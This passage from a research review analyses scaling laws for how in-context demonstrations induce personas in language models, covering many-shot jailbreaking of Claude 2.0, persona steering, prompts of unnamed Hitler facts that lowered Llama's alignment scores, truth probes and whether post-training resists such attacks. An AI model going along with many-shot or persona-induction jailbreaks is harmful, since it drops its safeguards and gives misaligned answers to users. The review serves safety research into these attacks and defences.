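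So the law takes the power law as an input and doesn't explain it. What it adds is a starting preference, which the simple power law lacks, and a formula for the crossover. The two characters are equally likely when the log-odds are zero, which happens at

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/s)

With γ = 1 and s = 0.5, overcoming a prior log-odds of −6 (about 1 in 400) takes 36 demonstrations, and overcoming −12 (about 1 in 160,000) takes 144. Doubling the prior log-odds therefore quadruples the number of demonstrations. If s were 1, the counts would be 6 and 12, and if s were 0.25, they would be about 1,300 and 20,700. How well a low prior works as a defence thus depends heavily on s, which post-training may or may not affect.

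### Steering as a change of prior

Bigelow and colleagues tested the law together with activation steering, which adds a persona vector to a model's activations while it runs. They made their vectors much as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did, and added them at whichever layer worked best, using different positive and negative strengths.

Their theory assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations, and that the log-odds of the concept rise in proportion to how far the activations point that way. Adding m times the vector should then add a constant to the log-odds, whatever is in the prompt:

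log-odds = a·m + b + γ·n^s

The new term is added to b, so steering acts like a change of prior. If a were 2, for instance, a strength of 1.5 would raise b from −6 to −3 and move the crossover in the earlier example from 36 demonstrations to 9. A strength of −1.5 would lower b to −9 and move the crossover to 81.

The main tests used five characters: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. For each of three instruction-tuned models, the researchers fitted the law to data from most of the steering strengths and used it to predict the model's behaviour at the rest. The table gives the correlations between predicted and measured behaviour.

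| Model | Probability of the character's answer | Crossover count N* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The first correlation was also 0.98 for the larger Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.96 for the scrambled sentiment labels, which involve no character. It fell to 0.87 for traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

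These predictions are good, but they were fairly easy to make. The held-out steering strengths lay among the fitted ones, and the shot counts were the same, so the test shows that the law can interpolate, not that a law fitted on 30 demonstrations could predict the crossover at 300. A high correlation is also easy to get when the probabilities are mostly near 0 or 1, because any S-curve that rises in about the right place will produce one.

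The stronger result is that the effects of steering and demonstrations are additive. Steering moved the learning curves left or right much as the formula predicts, and near the crossover a small change in either steering or demonstrations was enough to flip the model from one character to the other. We would expect this if b and the evidence were separate quantities inside the model, or at least behaved as if they were.

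The additivity has limits. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probabilities followed the expected S-curve up to steering strengths of about 3 for the first three characters and 1.5 for the other two. With much stronger steering, the answers drifted towards chance, even after many demonstrations. Steering had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini, another small model. In the models where steering worked, it usually worked at only one or a few layers. Narcissism was slower to cross over than the other characters and responded less to steering. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that both the vector and the demonstrations carried a weaker signal for it.

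### Mixed and repetitive demonstrations

A strict Bayesian with two fixed characters and independent demonstrations would have s = 1. A fitted s below 1 might mean the model isn't Bayesian, or that it treats later demonstrations as partly repeating earlier ones. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) include the second possibility in their model of jailbreaking in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*. (Multimodal models accept images as well as text.) They assume that a safety-trained model has two modes, safe and harmful, and that safety training makes the harmful mode's prior small but not zero.

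In its basic form, this posterior-reweighting model is the same as the two-character law, in which the log-odds rise linearly with the number of demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues add two terms. The first counts harmless demonstrations as evidence for the safe mode, so a mixed prompt shifts the model by the difference between the harmful and harmless evidence. The second subtracts an amount for every pair of harmful demonstrations that overlap in subject, because a demonstration adds less information when it resembles an earlier one.

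The overlap term would flatten the curve, but it can't be right for long prompts as it stands. Ten demonstrations make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. If each pair subtracted the same amount, the subtractions would eventually exceed the evidence, and further demonstrations would make the model safer. The overlap per pair would therefore have to shrink as the prompt grew.

The measured rates also hint at tapering. With 0, 4, 8 and 12 text demonstrations, the model Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers 21%, 44%, 53% and 62% of the time. In log-odds, the first four demonstrations added about 1.0 and the next two groups of four about 0.4 each, whereas a straight line would need equal steps. However, the conversion to log-odds assumes that the harmful mode always complies and the safe mode never does. If the harmful mode complied only some of the time, the later steps would be larger than they look.

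Zhang and colleagues think earlier two-mode theories, including Wolf's, lack sufficient direct evidence, and looked for the modes in the activations of the same Qwen model. They collected activations under different sets of demonstrations and fitted mixtures of one to four clusters. Two clusters fitted best on a standard score that penalises extra clusters. This is consistent with their assumption of two modes, but the prompts differed, so the clusters may partly reflect two kinds of prompt rather than two modes of the model.

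### An attention head that averages

In an appendix, Anil and colleagues give their own explanation, a toy model that doesn't involve beliefs. It is built around a single attention head, a component that takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. The early layers gather the useful information about each demonstration onto its last token. The head then averages the information from those tokens, weighting them equally, and writes the result onto the final question. The later layers use that average, and nothing else from the prompt, to produce an answer.

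The average of n random demonstrations differs from the average over all possible demonstrations by an amount that typically shrinks as 1/√n. Across random draws, these errors cancel to a first approximation. If the later layers respond nonlinearly, a remainder proportional to the square of the error, or 1/n, is left.

For example, suppose that each demonstration contributes either 0 or 1, with equal chances, and that the later layers turn the average x into a probability of 1 − x². As the prompt grows, x approaches one half and the probability approaches 0.75. With n demonstrations the expected probability is 0.75 − 0.25/n, which is 0.5 for one demonstration, 0.725 for ten and 0.7475 for a hundred. The gap from 0.75 shrinks as a power law with an exponent of 1. As long as the limiting probability isn't zero, the NLL approaches its limit at the same rate.

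A second derivation in the appendix gives the same exponent. An attention head's weights must add up to one, and some weight always goes to the special token that marks the start of the text. If this token gets as much weight as ten demonstrations, its share of the total with n demonstrations is 10/(n + 10), which is half at n = 10 and 9% at n = 100. This equals 1/(1 + n/10), so the start token acts like a prior worth ten demonstrations, and its influence follows a bounded power law with n_c = 10 and an exponent of 1.

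Arora and colleagues argue that the toy model must be wrong because it predicts a curve that levels off only when there are many demonstrations, whereas real models' curves also level off near zero. This objection works better against the sampling error, which is largest near zero demonstrations, than against the start token, whose influence is already flat there.

A more serious difficulty is that the toy model always gives an exponent of 1, while Anil and colleagues found that the exponent varies with model size, at least on insults. They showed that a power law can arise from plain averaging, without any weighing of characters, but left testing both mechanisms to future work.

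Averaging might also help explain why the evidence from added demonstrations tapers off. Ideal updating sums the evidence, but an attention head averages it, and the average is the same for 10 identical demonstrations as for 1,000. The number of demonstrations affects the head's output only indirectly, for instance by shrinking the start token's share of attention. This mechanism is a guess, since a network with many heads and layers may well have better ways to count.

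### Reading the belief from the activations

Behaviour alone can't show whether anything inside a model corresponds to a posterior. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for such a correspondence in small transformers they trained on artificial tasks. In one task, each sequence records the rolls of one of three biased dice, and the model has to infer the die from the rolls so far. The exact posterior is easy to calculate.

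For each die, they computed a task vector by averaging the network's activations over many long sequences and subtracting the average over all dice. Three task vectors form the corners of a triangle, and any point inside it is a blend of the three, with weights that add up to one. As a sequence went on, the activations moved from inside the triangle towards the correct corner, and the weights of the blend closely followed the exact posterior. The same held for two other tasks.

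The weights also controlled the output. When Yan and colleagues replaced the blend with one they chose, the model's predictions moved most of the way to what the new blend implied. The mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero for identical distributions), fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for the dice.

They then tried real characters on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with statements from the collection that Bigelow and colleagues used. Each prompt listed up to 128 statements by one of three characters and ended with the cue "Another statement about myself:". Each character had a weight of one third with no statements, and the right character's weight rose to 0.95 with 128.

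Yan and colleagues call this evidence qualitative because nobody knows the true posterior for a real character. The experiment also doesn't test how strongly the default assistant character persists when demonstrations point to another one, which is the question that matters most for post-training. The three weights had to add up to one and none of them represented the default assistant, so the results only show the model inferring which of three characters is speaking.

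The small transformers used a second method for tasks absent from their training. A model trained on enough different dice could track how often each face of an unfamiliar die had come up. It stored these statistics in directions almost at right angles to the task vectors. Erasing the task-vector directions ruined performance on the main training tasks but removed at most 13% of what the model gained from context on unfamiliar ones. Erasing the directions that held the statistics removed 85% to nearly 100% of the gain on unfamiliar tasks and at most 4% on the main training tasks.

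These two methods resemble the two Bayesian learners described earlier, one that recognises a character from a list and one that estimates a rate. If large models also have both, a character that is common in the training text and an invented set of habits could follow different curves. In twelve pretrained models, Yan and colleagues found a similar separation between ordinary word tasks, such as giving antonyms, and artificially altered versions. They only observed the activations in these larger models and didn't intervene.

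Task vectors don't always exist. When the right continuation depended on matching brackets that could be arbitrarily far back, the model's activations no longer settled into a simple summary, and the method failed. A character's answers to short, separate questions probably resemble the dice case more than the bracket case, but a long story with a plot may not.

### Where the laws agree and part

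The table below uses invented numbers to compare three laws for the NLL, each set to reach a probability of one half at 36 demonstrations. The first two start from log-odds of −6. In the first, every demonstration adds the same evidence, and in the second, the evidence tapers with s = 0.5. The third is a power law with an exponent of 0.5 and no floor.

| Demonstrations | Equal evidence | Tapering evidence | Power law |
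| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.84 | 5.01 | 4.16 |
| 4 | 5.34 | 4.02 | 2.08 |
| 16 | 3.37 | 2.13 | 1.04 |
| 36 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 0.009 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| 144 | under 0.0000001 | 0.002 | 0.35 |

All three NLL curves fall throughout, and all three rise when converted to probabilities. Near the crossover, modestly adjusting the parameters would make them hard to tell apart. They differ at the two ends. With no demonstrations, the Bayesian laws give an NLL of about 6, while the simple power law has no finite value.

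After the crossover, the law of Bigelow and colleagues diverges from the power law it was built from. Its NLL falls roughly as e^(−b−γn^s), which is slower than an ordinary exponential but eventually much faster than any power of n. Bigelow and colleagues tested the law on probabilities, where 99% and 99.99% look the same even though their NLLs differ by a factor of about 100. Anil and colleagues plotted personality curves on the NLL scale, and these stayed close to straight at NLLs far below 0.69. This favours the power law in this region, unless averaging over unequal questions has straightened the curves.

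The laws also differ in the maximum probability they allow. In Arora and colleagues' version, the probability levels off at p, the rate at which the character itself gives the answer. A power law with a floor of K levels off at e^(−K). If the evidence tapers instead, the probability always approaches 1, which is acceptable for yes/no questions but not for whole paragraphs, where the floor is well above zero.

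For post-training, the explanations differ most in how many more demonstrations a lower prior requires. If every demonstration provides equal evidence, the number needed rises linearly with the log prior odds against the character. If later demonstrations provide less evidence, each further unit of log odds requires more demonstrations than the one before. The power law is closer to this second case, since the number of demonstrations grows as C^(1/α). For a learner that estimates rates, the number rises faster still, because it grows with the prior odds rather than their logarithm.

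### Is in-context learning really Bayesian?

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) is the most direct attack on the Bayesian view. It tests the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the examples carries no information. Suppose a model has seen the results of 50 patients in a drug trial and has to predict another. It could predict the result directly, or it could first invent results for some further patients and then predict. The invented results add no information, so the second prediction, averaged over everything the model might have invented, should equal the direct one.

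Falck and colleagues showed models such as Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a series of simulated coin tosses, had them continue it, and checked whether their predictions drifted. After seeing 50 tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more frequent when the models generated 100. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 clearly failed on a short medical task written in words. In a separate check, the researchers found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became more certain too slowly as the data grew. They concluded that their results falsified the Bayesian hypothesis.

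They also suggested that instruction tuning might explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the coins than the older GPT-3. If so, a Bayesian law could fit a base model better than its chat version, which would make the two harder to compare.

Falck and colleagues acknowledge that some failure was inevitable. Nothing in a transformer's design enforces the property, and small errors accumulate over a long continuation. Even networks trained specifically to imitate Bayesian prediction have the problem. *Position* (2025) reports that their predictions become slightly too narrow over the first few self-generated samples and then stabilize.

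Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, saw a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They had the model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then steadied. When they began the list with a few answers that the model had given independently, most of the drift disappeared. Steady averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it. The timing is also the reverse of what Falck and colleagues found with coins, where models were more coherent over short continuations, so neither result gives a general rule for when models are coherent.

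In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that transformers do not perform exact Bayesian updating, because reordering the same examples can change their predictions. They measure the shortfall as a model's extra negative log-likelihood (NLL) compared with an ideal Bayesian, and show that it splits into two parts: the error that would remain after averaging over all orders, and the additional error from using just one order.

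On simple sequences, the models predicted almost as well as an ideal Bayesian. After 256 coin tosses, Qwen 2.5 7B's loss was 0.020 bits per prediction higher than the ideal Bayesian's, and the 14B version's was 0.011 bits higher. A fair coin toss carries one bit. This alone is weak evidence for the Bayesian explanation, because any sensible method gives nearly the same prediction after that many tosses. Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with a learner that predicts the frequencies it has seen so far. The models were closer to the Bayesian, and the difference was largest after only a few examples, when the two learners disagree most.

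None of these tests used characters or post-trained reluctance, and they all test a more specific claim than the persona laws need. A law such as b + γ·n^s requires only that demonstrations change the log-odds in a regular way from a starting point that other interventions can shift. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it, since other formulas fit as well.

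The order effects limit what a fitted prior can mean. Bigelow and colleagues note that their law describes averages over many sequences of demonstrations better than individual results. They compare this to crowds of people, whose average judgement can be close to optimal even when most individual judgements aren't. A model with a fitted N* of 36 might therefore switch character after 20 demonstrations in one order and after 60 in another.

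## When demonstrations induce a character and when they only set a pattern

A law such as b + γ·n^s can fit a model that has taken on a new personality or one that has merely learned to answer No. A good fit therefore doesn't show whether the model picked up the form of the answers, one trait of the person giving them, or that person's whole character. To tell these apart, researchers have to ask questions that differ from the demonstrations.

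### Pattern, trait and character

If the answer in every demonstration of a character who is bored by music happens to be No, a model may learn only to say No, and it will then also say No to "Is Paris in France?" Balancing the Yes and No answers, as in the yes/no experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, rules this out. Researchers can also keep the form of the demonstrations and make the content neutral. If the curve of the model's behavior against the number of demonstrations rises just as fast, the model was not responding to the character.

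A model that has picked up the trait will show it even when copying the form of the demonstrations wouldn't produce it. If a user asks for a plan for a friend's wedding, the model might leave out the band. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) defines a fine-tuned persona as generalising if its behaviour appears in answers to prompts from outside the training domain. The same test works for demonstrations, but the paper counts single tendencies such as sycophancy as personas, so a model could pass by adopting just one trait.

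A model shows a whole character only if its behavior changes in ways the demonstrations never illustrated and those changes fit one person. Demonstrations that show only boredom with music are unlikely to induce such a character, because that boredom reveals little about someone's politics or birthplace. The demonstrations have to point to someone the model already knows or can infer.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how varied questions can distinguish a model following a rule from one playing a role. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B, an open assistant model, two kinds of conversation to continue. In one, the user announces "opposite day" and the assistant then answers two questions wrongly. In the other, the assistant talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself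 as a god. The table gives the share of yes/no questions that the model then answered correctly.

| Questions about | Empty prompt | Opposite day | Chakra conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic science | 99% | 12% | 95% |
| What the model is | 90% | 27% | 63% |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

The opposite-day prompt made the model's answers worse on every subject tested. The chakra conversation reversed its answers to questions a mystic would get wrong and made its answers about itself worse, but barely changed its answers on basic science. Plotting wrong answers to the chakra questions alone could not have shown this difference. But the opposite-day prompt included an explicit instruction, so the model was not learning from examples alone.

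### Compliance with an unseen kind of request

Anil and colleagues ran a similar test on many-shot jailbreaking. They asked Claude 2.0 for deceptive content after demonstrations that contained none. The model kept refusing when all the demonstrations came from the discrimination category, but when they came from every category except deception, it complied about as often as it did after demonstrations of deception.

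This result suggests that varied demonstrations point to a "complying speaker", someone who answers any request. Adding a third character to the two-character law from the previous section can explain why variety would matter. Suppose that, relative to the default assistant, the model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 for a bigot who is otherwise well behaved, and 1 to 100,000 for a speaker who complies with everything. Each discriminatory demonstration multiplies both odds by 9, so the complying speaker remains a hundred times less likely than the bigot no matter how many of these the prompt contains. A demonstration from another category multiplies only the complying speaker's odds by 9. After three discriminatory demonstrations and three from another category, the complying speaker is about five times as likely as the default assistant and seven times as likely as the bigot.

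On this account, the narrow demonstrations are strong evidence for the wrong character. But the narrow prompt may have failed partly because it did not show the right form of answer. In the samples that Anil and colleagues printed, discrimination had an argument in prose, while the other three categories had numbered lists. The researchers also tried only one narrow category against one target, so it is hard to know how general the failure is.

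Compliance is not wholly general either, since some of what the model learned was evidently tied to the subject. When the researchers left out each of the four categories in turn, the model usually complied less with the missing category than it did after matching demonstrations, although the rate still rose steadily with n. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for varied topics in their tests of very long prompts. This is more consistent with a general habit of answering than with a character.

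The topic-mismatch experiment is good evidence that demonstrations can convey more than a pattern, but not that they convey a whole character. Even if they made the model play a speaker who complies with requests on any topic, compliance would be that speaker's only known trait. Nobody checked whether these prompts also changed the model's politics, its manner or how it describes itself.

### Facts about an unnamed person

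Biographical facts allow a better test, because a real person's life, opinions and manner go together in the training text. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, a model fine-tuned on archaic bird names then answered as if it were still the nineteenth century. In February 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues tried to get the same kind of effect from the prompt alone in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*.

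The researchers' main character was Adolf Hitler. Each demonstration was a harmless question and answer about details such as his birthplace, daily habits or taste in music, and none gave his name. The researchers then asked the model two sets of five questions, putting each question 20 times, in separate conversations. The identity questions were about the model's name, birthplace, parents' names and year of birth. The other questions were unrelated to biography, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world and whom it would invite to a dinner party. A second model scored these answers from 0 to 100 for alignment, meaning roughly how benign they were.

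Llama 3.3 70B Instruct identified as Hitler in half of its answers when given about 6 facts, and in nearly all when given 15. The rise followed an S-curve that Bigelow and colleagues' law fitted well. The model's alignment score fell over the same range, from about 92 to 53, according to the post's summary figure. It fell to between 20 and 30 at 32 facts, according to another figure in the same post.

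The identity questions are weak evidence of a new character, because a model can work out who the facts describe and simply answer with that name. The alignment questions are much stronger evidence. No demonstration concerned ethics or politics, so the model must have drawn on other information about the person. GPT-4.1 answered the identity questions as Hitler about 90% of the time, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. Llama's alignment score also fell less on a wider set of 38 questions, from about 91 to 74, because many of them, especially those about AI and society, gave it little opportunity to express the character.

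Surface patterns could still determine which character answered. Berczi and colleagues mixed Hitler facts with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers, such as "As an AI, I don't have a birthplace", and put a pair of markers around only the Hitler facts. When the final question had the same markers, the model answered as Hitler almost every time. Without them, it stayed closer to the assistant. Moving the markers to the assistant's answers reversed the result. One prompt can therefore support two characters at once, so a single log-odds for the whole prompt would not accurately describe either character.

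Prompts with up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or old names for birds left the model's character essentially unchanged, although all three sets came from the fine-tuning study. Berczi and colleagues think that demonstrations can bring out a character only if it is coherent and common in the training text, and that lists of dishes or birds don't point clearly enough to one.

The amount of text about a character can't be the whole explanation. Facts that matched the villain of the first *Terminator* film made GPT-4.1 give villainous answers about 44% of the time after a single example, and 70–79% of the time with more. Llama reached only about 30% with 32 examples, even though it had adopted the Hitler persona more readily than GPT-4.1. A ranking of models by how easily they change character may depend on which character the researchers choose.

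### The dose-response across fifteen characters

Sturgeon and colleagues used the same method on characters based on ten historical figures, such as Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five generic types, such as an Athenian chronicler. They asked five identity questions and five open-ended ones, each five times, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge the answers. Open-ended answers received a worldview score from 0 for a generic assistant to 100 for someone deeply in character.

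We calculated the last column of the table from the paper's figures. It shows the worldview score we would expect if the model simply switched between two speakers, scoring 5.3 as the default assistant and 59.0 as the character. The 59.0 is the average score when a system prompt (an opening instruction) described the character in detail.

| Facts in the prompt | Identity adopted | Worldview score | Expected from switching |
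| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0% | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 0.0% | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 0.0% | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 10.4% | 4.9 | 10.9 |
| 8 | 15.2% | 7.2 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 25.1% | 13.1 | 18.8 |
| 15 | 37.3% | 25.5 | 25.3 |
| 20 | 46.9% | 28.4 | 30.5 |
| 32 | 50.4% | 30.4 | 32.4 |

From 15 facts onwards, the measured scores are close to the expected ones, as they would be if a model that gives the character's name usually has the character's outlook too. Between 6 and 10 facts, the worldview score is well below the expected one. One possible explanation is that the model can identify the character before it answers other questions as that character would. The averages aren't enough to tell whether this is right, because different characters may account for the two columns.

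They also hide the gap between the famous characters and the obscure ones, who never appeared, so the average of 50.4% may be far from the rate for most characters. If eight characters reached 95% and the other seven never appeared, the average would be almost the same. This gap is why the 95% confidence interval at 32 facts runs from about 33% to 68%. The average rises slowly, but the curves for individual characters might be steep and pass one half at different numbers of facts. A crossover count fitted to the average would be about 32, whereas the same model passed one half with about 6 of the Hitler facts.

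With the system prompt, identity adoption was 100% for all fifteen, so Llama could play the obscure characters but could not identify them from the facts. In terms of the law, an obscure character probably has a low prior log-odds b. Its evidence rate γ is probably low too, because a birthplace is no evidence for a person whose birthplace the model doesn't know. The generic types are even harder to identify, since they have no famous name or mother for the model to recall. Sturgeon and colleagues do not list adoption by character, so we can't check how many of the zeros were generic types.

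Ordinary people are an extreme case of obscurity. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) tested whether details such as a participant's age, given as interview questions and answers, helped models predict that person's behaviour in psychology experiments. The effect was negligible, with standardised values from −0.02 to 0.02. Richer information helps more, but perhaps not by conveying a character. In *HugAgent* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting how someone's beliefs would change dropped sharply, to 39%, when the answers in its prompt came from a different participant. Models were evidently using the individual's answers, but they failed to keep the person's identity consistent across subjects, which the researchers attribute to matching related pieces of context. For someone the model has never read about, demonstrations may supply little more than a collection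 of traits.

### What the truth probe found

A model that talks like Darwin may or may not treat Darwin's mistaken beliefs as true. To find out, Sturgeon and colleagues used a truth probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. They trained it on 800 true and 800 false statements, so that true ones tend to score higher. Then they scored new statements with a character's facts in the prompt.

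The main comparison was between falsehoods a character would have believed and falsehoods on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. If the model had adopted Darwin's worldview, the scores of the falsehoods he believed should have moved towards those of true statements. With 32 facts in the prompt, the scores of both kinds of falsehood fell, but those of the believed falsehoods fell less. The difference was in the expected direction for all fifteen characters in Llama, but it was far too small to make the believed falsehoods look true. In Qwen 3 8B, it was about 3% of the distance between an average false statement and an average true one.

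Truths that the character's era rejected, such as germ theory for someone living before the 1850s, did not fall significantly further than truths the era accepted.

Even the small difference depends only partly on which character the facts describe. In Llama it was 0.88 on the probe's raw scale with the character's own facts, 0.67 (about three quarters as large) with facts about the other fourteen characters, and about 0.35 with neutral encyclopedia facts. These figures come from layer 30, where the team's own check found that the probe did no better than chance on statements in chat format. At layer 56, where the probe worked well, the difference with the character's own facts was 0.46. In Qwen, only the character's own facts produced a positive difference.

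To test belief through behaviour, the researchers also wrote a character's false belief into the model's side of a conversation and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A version of Llama fine-tuned to be the character defended 14% of these false beliefs, compared with 65% of the character's true ones. Demonstrations and system prompts produced even less resistance. The model often stayed in character while it backed down, which makes the test harder to interpret. The researchers described Darwin as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, for example, so giving way to experts might be in character for him.

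Other kinds of training did produce large changes on these tests, so the small effect of demonstrations is not just because the tests are insensitive. Llama fine-tuned on bad medical advice became broadly misaligned and defended 56% of false claims. Its scores for falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities moved 28% of the way towards true, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on a character moved that character's false beliefs by only 5%. Longer character training that included DPO raised the share of beliefs defended to 62%.

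Using a similar probe, Lampinen and colleagues found instead that the scores for questions on the conversation's topic reversed, so that false answers scored as more factual than true ones. This happened in the chakra conversation and in another about machine consciousness, while general facts kept their usual scores. When two copies of a model argued, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the scores shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story that the assistant had written as fiction changed the scores much less.

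Differences in method could explain the conflict. Lampinen and colleagues took their readings at the model's own Yes or No answer, after conversations in which the assistant had already argued for the claims. Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's turn, and their prompts contained only biography. They report that scoring statements in the assistant's turn made no significant difference, so the content of the prompts is the likelier cause. A few facts about Darwin's life may influence the model much less than a long conversation in which it has already taken a side.

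### A performance or a change of speaker

On one reading of these results, the trained assistant is the speaker throughout, and it plays whichever character it infers the user has in mind. This would explain why the model abandons Darwin's errors so easily, and why GPT-4.1 could give Hitler's name without adopting much of his outlook.

Some of the model's answers support this reading. In the comments under *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a reader said they had repeated part of the experiment with 15 facts. Llama replied that the user seemed to be building a profile of someone, and discussed that person's likely views in the third person. The researchers answered that they had seen the same thing and that induction by demonstrations is "largely role-play". However, the reader had put all the facts into one user message, so nothing in the prompt showed the assistant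 speaking as the character. The model may be more likely to comment on the character in that format than after a series of first-person answers.

Characters that come from fine-tuning seem harder to remove. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts and then filled its prompt with ordinary assistant answers. Those answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment when the model had been trained for two passes through the data, but only 14% after five passes. The team's early experiments also suggest that models are more often aware of playing a part when the character comes from the prompt than from fine-tuning.

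The rival reading is that the speaker does change and the truth probe measures the wrong thing. To predict what Darwin would write, a model must track both what is true and what Darwin believed. Sturgeon and colleagues found that Llama's activations represent these separately. A second classifier distinguished, with 95% accuracy, falsehoods a character would accept from those the character would reject, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's. A complete change of speaker could therefore shift activations along the second classifier's direction and barely affect the truth probe's reading.

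In Shanahan and colleagues' view of role-play, the assistant is itself a part that the model plays, so there need not be an underlying speaker. Lampinen and colleagues also interpret their reversals as role-play. If role-play can leave a probe's scores almost unchanged in one experiment and reverse them in another, we can't use the scores to choose between the two readings. Lampinen and colleagues also warn that a direction that tracks truth in an empty prompt may represent something else later in a conversation.

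The behavioural evidence leans towards the assistant performing the character, at least for assistant models given up to 32 facts. If so, a fitted prior log-odds partly reflects how readily the assistant takes on a role, not only how improbable the character is. All of these experiments used post-trained models. A base model has no trained assistant to perform the character, so giving the same facts to a base model and its instruction-tuned version would test this more directly than another probe.

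## How post-training changes the curve, from base to instruction-tuned model

Post-training can make a character harder to bring out by making it less likely at the start or by weakening the effect of each demonstration. Suppose a model's log-odds for the character who is bored by music are b + γ·√n after n demonstrations, where b is the starting log-odds and γ sets the strength of the demonstrations' effect. A model with b = −12 and γ = 1 and a model with b = −6 and γ = 0.5 both need 144 demonstrations to reach even odds. But if a sentence elsewhere in the prompt raised the log-odds by 6, the first model would need 36 demonstrations and the second would need none.

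Anil and colleagues concluded that ordinary post-training raises the intercept C and leaves the exponent α unchanged. If they are right, the fitted intercept captures most of what post-training did to a character, and a long enough prompt can undo it. Most later evidence supports this conclusion where the training was light or general. The clearest exception comes from Ackerman and Panickssery, who fine-tuned a model specifically to resist many-shot jailbreaking.

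### Curves during ordinary post-training

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* uses "intercept" in two opposite senses. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning increase the intercept according to the main text, but decrease it according to the caption of the figure that shows those results. The main text refers to the height of the NLL curve, which rises as the bad answer becomes less likely, while the caption apparently refers to the probability of that answer with no demonstrations, which falls. The first sense matches C in the formula, so a higher intercept there means the model is less likely to give the bad answer.

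Anil and colleagues measured the curve at several points during each stage of training. For supervised fine-tuning, they used the insult questions and five checkpoints, from a tenth of the way through to the end. For reinforcement learning, they used five checkpoints on the insults and three on requests for deceptive content. In each case the curve moved up as training went on, and further demonstrations kept lowering the NLL about as fast as before.

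Reinforcement learning had a larger effect than supervised fine-tuning. The NLLs plotted for insults lie between roughly 100 and 120 during supervised fine-tuning and between roughly 100 and 160 during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked whether the rise during reinforcement learning came mainly from a change in how sharply the model concentrates its probability, and concluded that it did not.

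Even the earliest checkpoint in these results had been through some fine-tuning, so the curves show what happens within each stage but not the total change from the base model. The only evidence is also plotted curves without error bars, where a modest change in the exponent would be easy to miss.

Anil and colleagues add in a footnote that they saw no significant shift in the floor K during either kind of training. The floor affects how steep a curve looks on logarithmic axes. For example, an insulting reply with C = 60, K = 60 and α = 0.25 (invented figures) has an NLL of 120 with one demonstration and 90 with sixteen, a fall of 25%. If training raises the one-demonstration NLL to 160 without changing α, the fall over the same range becomes 31% if the whole increase is in C, and 19% if it is all in K. The curves stay parallel only if C and K rise in proportion, or if K is close to zero,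 which is unlikely for a reply of several sentences. Parallel-looking curves are therefore only a rough sign that α has stayed the same.

### Training aimed at the attack

General post-training rarely includes long runs of bad examples, so it might not teach a model to resist them. Anil and colleagues tested this by training on such prompts directly. They built a fine-tuning set in which the demonstrated questions, the demonstrated answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, which gives eight combinations. The final answer was always harmless. Each training prompt contained 1 to 10 demonstrations, and the test prompts contained up to 30.

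As before, about a billion tokens of this fine-tuning made harmful answers less likely at every number of demonstrations, but adding harmful demonstrations still made such answers more likely at much the same rate.

The result was different for harmless answers. Before the training, harmless demonstrations made a harmless answer more likely, as in ordinary in-context learning, but by the end the curve was flat. The researchers think the model had already learned what harmless answers looked like, so the demonstrations added nothing. A flat curve can therefore mean either that the model is resisting the demonstrations or that it would have given the demonstrated answer without them.

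For the reinforcement-learning version, the team started from a smaller member of the Claude 2.0 family that had not yet been through that stage. They replaced the harmlessness prompts in the usual training mixture with many-shot attacks of up to 10 demonstrations. Early in training the attacks sometimes worked, and the scoring model penalised the harmful answers. Again the intercept rose and the exponent did not fall. Increasing the attacks' share of the mixture, up to half, made no qualitative difference.

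This time harmless answers also became less likely, even after harmless demonstrations. Anil and colleagues suspect that the model had developed its own way of writing harmless answers, which differed from those in the test set. If so, harmful answers may have become less likely partly for the same reason, since they too were fixed texts from another source. A model can become less likely to produce a particular wording without becoming less likely to misbehave.

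The researchers concluded that none of this training offered lasting protection and that an effective defence would have to lower the exponent or raise the floor. They left open whether a different kind of fine-tuning could do either.

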